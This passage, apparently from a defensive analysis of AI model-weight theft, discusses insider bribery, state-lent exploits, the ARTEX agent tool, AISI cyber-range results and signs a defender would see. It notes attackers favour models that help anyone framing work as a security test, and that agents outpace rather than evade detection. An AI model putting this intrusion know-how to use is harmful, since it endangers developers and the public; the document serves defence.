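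Both plans depended on extortion. A silent theft produces no ransom to share, so the crew would need to pay the insider a fixed sum, presumably with the client's money. We know about both offers because the employees reported them. Employees who accept have strong reasons to keep quiet, so we can't tell from these cases how often such offers work.

Two-person approval makes bribery much less promising. Suppose 5% of the staff who can approve copying the weights would take a bribe and half would report the offer. A crew that has to bribe one approver succeeds in 5% of attempts and is reported in 50%. If it has to bribe two, and they decide independently, it succeeds in 0.25% of attempts and is reported in 75%. These percentages are invented, and close colleagues might not decide independently, but a second approver would still lower the crew's chance of success and raise its chance of exposure.

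However, two-person approval only controls copying, and an insider can also help by sharing information. Someone who works with the model could tell the crew which checkpoint is worth taking and which small files a working copy needs, knowledge that most crews lack. They could also explain who approves copies and how closely anyone reads the logs. Reporting channels that staff trust, and that don't punish someone for having listened to an offer, are probably a better defence against this.

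The one advantage for a state of recruiting through a crew is that an employee who would refuse to spy for a foreign government might take money from someone who appears to be an ordinary criminal. Otherwise an intelligence service is better placed to recruit people itself. It can spend a year getting to know one person, whereas the offers to Tidy and the Tesla employee came from people who had little reason to expect loyalty.

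### Borrowing a state's tools and protection

Crews are used to working with exploits that somebody else wrote. The Medusa advisory found no indication that the group develops its own, but the group has used some up to a week before the flaws became public, after getting early access from sources the agencies could not identify. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that Medusa buys these exploits or races to use flaws before victims patch them. A state could supply better exploits, and the crew would have to change very little about how it works.

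A state can also lend criminals things they can't buy, including the attack methods that RAND thought only leading states could use. It can more easily protect them from arrest, as Russia did for EvilCorp and the criminals involved in the Yahoo breach.

A state has less need of a crew if it has to lend the crew most of the skills for the job. If the state provides the exploit, the plan and an officer to supervise, the crew contributes mainly labour. That might matter to a government with good tools but too few skilled hackers. The crew may also already have access to the developer or one of its suppliers, though the state could buy that access itself. Otherwise, the crew mainly gives the state a way to pass the break-in off as ordinary crime.

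Lent tools can undermine that explanation, as espionage tools did in the ransomware attack Symantec described. A crew might also use a valuable exploit on its own victims. Once a security company noticed, the software's maker would fix the flaw, and the state could no longer use the exploit in its other operations. A state therefore has good reason to lend crews only tools it can do without, which probably excludes those most useful against a well-defended AI developer.

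Tools that anyone can download don't have this problem. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, directs AI models to carry out intrusions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists among its users Storm-0940, a China-aligned group; Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group; and a South Korean gang whose seven suspected members allegedly stole about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. Since spies and gangs both use ARTEX, investigators who find it on a network can't tell from that alone which of them broke in. A state that uses such a tool gets some deniability without hiring anyone, so a crew has less to offer it.

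### What AI agents have done in tests

A crew with no broker, insider or state officer to help it could get technical skill from AI agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with ordinary software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well agents break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network.

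| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The earlier results for "The Last Ones" come from The Decoder, and the later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expected a higher limit would have improved the results.

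These early tests were easy in important ways. AISI describes the networks as small, and they had no active defenders or defensive software. The models started with access to the networks, could try again after failing, and were not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts. On a real network, each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice, so completing 6 of 10 runs doesn't mean a 60% chance of a successful theft.

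Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, is much harder. It has stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal. AISI had not expected any public model to solve it in 2026.

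Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Even a tiny crew could afford hundreds of runs at those prices. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy is a fairly good stand-in for part of an AI developer because the simulated company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its research systems apart from its office network. But a run ended once the model gained administrator control of the research systems, so the model never had to find a terabyte of weights, get permission to read them or move them past an egress limit.

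AISI also lists many limitations. It had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber attacks, but outside users of the public versions would face those safeguards. One Windows security feature was off, the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Software could block malicious activity on individual machines, but no security team was watching.

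A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, though they had no passwords. This makes Zero Energy a worse test of an attack from outside, but more relevant to a crew that has bought access, since that crew would also start with some internal access.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers a different set of tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The newest models can evidently do work that once required a skilled specialist, though less reliably than their perfect score on one network suggests.

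### Can agents stay hidden?

None of these results measures stealth. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned against treating Zero Energy as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security. Diario TI reports that he said such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. But Haigh thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

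The best evidence from real attacks is an FBI notice of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. The FBI found that the tool lets people with little expertise run several complex operations at once, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026). Its noisy traffic may trigger alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, but some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which left defenders little time to coordinate a response.

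Help from AI agents is useful to an extortion crew but may be the wrong kind for a slow theft. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection. Agents have mostly shown that they can outpace detection rather than avoid it, and an egress limit makes outpacing it much harder.

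Suppose an agent cuts the time needed to reach the weights from 14 days to three hours. Without a cap on outgoing data, copying a terabyte at 10 Gbit/s takes about 14 minutes, so the whole theft shrinks from two weeks to little more than three hours. With a cap of 1 GB a day, the theft shrinks from 1,064 days to 1,050, or by just over 1%. Faster agents are therefore a strong argument for hard limits on outgoing data, especially at companies that rely on a person to read an alert and respond.

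Agents could still help with a long theft. They don't get ill or bored, and they could monitor a stolen account for months at little cost. But the Astra models' typical runs on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, and neither AISI range required a model to stay unnoticed for weeks. An agent that makes one conspicuous mistake a month would do well in these tests but would probably fail at a year-long theft.

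### How criminals' agents perform in practice

Criminals' agents have so far been less impressive than the models in AISI's tests. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

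The choice of model may partly explain the difference. The FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these were cheap, capable enough and would apparently help anyone who described the work as a security test. AISI tested some of the strongest models available, without the safeguards that a criminal customer would face.

That difference may not last long. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests they trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so an equivalent open model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027 if the gap holds. AISI has cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Still, a developer planning its defences for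 the next few years should assume that crews will get much better agents.

Agents also seem better at finding some victim than at breaking into a particular one. Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, according to iAfrica. Storm-0940 targeted more than 2,250 customers of one software supplier, and investigators identified at least 162 successful break-ins. These figures are minimums, but they suggest success rates of around 4% to 7%. An extortion crew can profit at those rates because it can ignore the victims it misses, but a crew hired to rob one AI company has to get into that company. However, the FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, and using them to reach a better-protected network, so a developer's partners may be more exposed than the developer.

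Some of the people who run these agents don't protect their own systems. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that Check Point researchers found 2,557 computers that had hosted ARTEX control panels, 1,608 of which anyone could reach over the internet. The researchers got into the databases of ten misconfigured copies. A client would have good reason to worry about hiring such a crew, since the agent's records could reveal the target and what the crew was looking for. Using an agent may therefore raise the chances of both success and exposure.

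Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors, and it found and fixed several real problems. Frontier developers can also use their newest model on their own networks before outsiders have access to it. If open models trail by four to six months, developers have about that long to find and fix what a crew's agent would later discover. These searches would help against every arrangement except bribery, but developers would have to keep repeating them because each change to the network can introduce new errors.

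The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), so a better-equipped crew will probably extort more victims unless somebody pays it to do something else.

### What a defender would see

Each arrangement would look different from inside the developer's network, and most would at first look like ordinary crime or ordinary work.

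| Arrangement | Likely first impression | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| The crew sells the entry | A minor malware alert or a stolen login | Someone with different tools or habits takes over the access, and no demand follows |
| The crew recruits an employee | Normal activity by authorised staff | A colleague reports an offer, or someone asks for a copy they don't need |
| The state lends tools | A known crew with an unusually good exploit | The crew ignores customer records and other files it could use for extortion |
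| The crew uses AI agents | A burst of automated requests and failed logins | Quiet activity continues after the burst, especially near the weights |

A security team that removes some malware and receives no ransom demand has most likely stopped the attack in time. But it would also receive no demand if a broker had sold the access to a buyer who didn't want money, so the team could wrongly conclude that it had stopped the attack.

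A ransom demand doesn't rule out theft for a state either. A second crew may have bought the same access as the spies, or a crew the spies hired may be trying to earn extra money after the theft. Even when an intruder encrypts model files, as JADEPUFFER did, someone may also have copied the weights.

Before closing such a case, the developer should find out which accounts and machines the intruder controlled, and whether any could reach the weights. It should check whether anyone opened the weight files or the tokenizer and serving code, and whether its records account for all the data that left. If a supplier holds a copy, the supplier should do the same. The search should also cover a second intruder, since the buyer may still have access after the first is removed. Watching for large data transfers, as the FBI advises, is sensible but would miss a slow theft.

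Most intrusions that look like ordinary crime are ordinary crime, so checking each one for stolen weights has to be cheap enough to repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 hides a theft of weights from a model that cost $200 million to train. A check that reliably caught the theft in time would then be worth up to $200,000 per case, before counting any harm from misuse. A developer that keeps its weights on a few machines, with logs that nobody can edit, should be able to run the check for far less.

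An early check is also more useful when the egress limit is tight, because the limit slows the copying. A developer that finds the transfer within a few weeks can still prevent the theft of almost all of the model. If it just cleans the first infected laptop and closes the case, the copying may continue for months.
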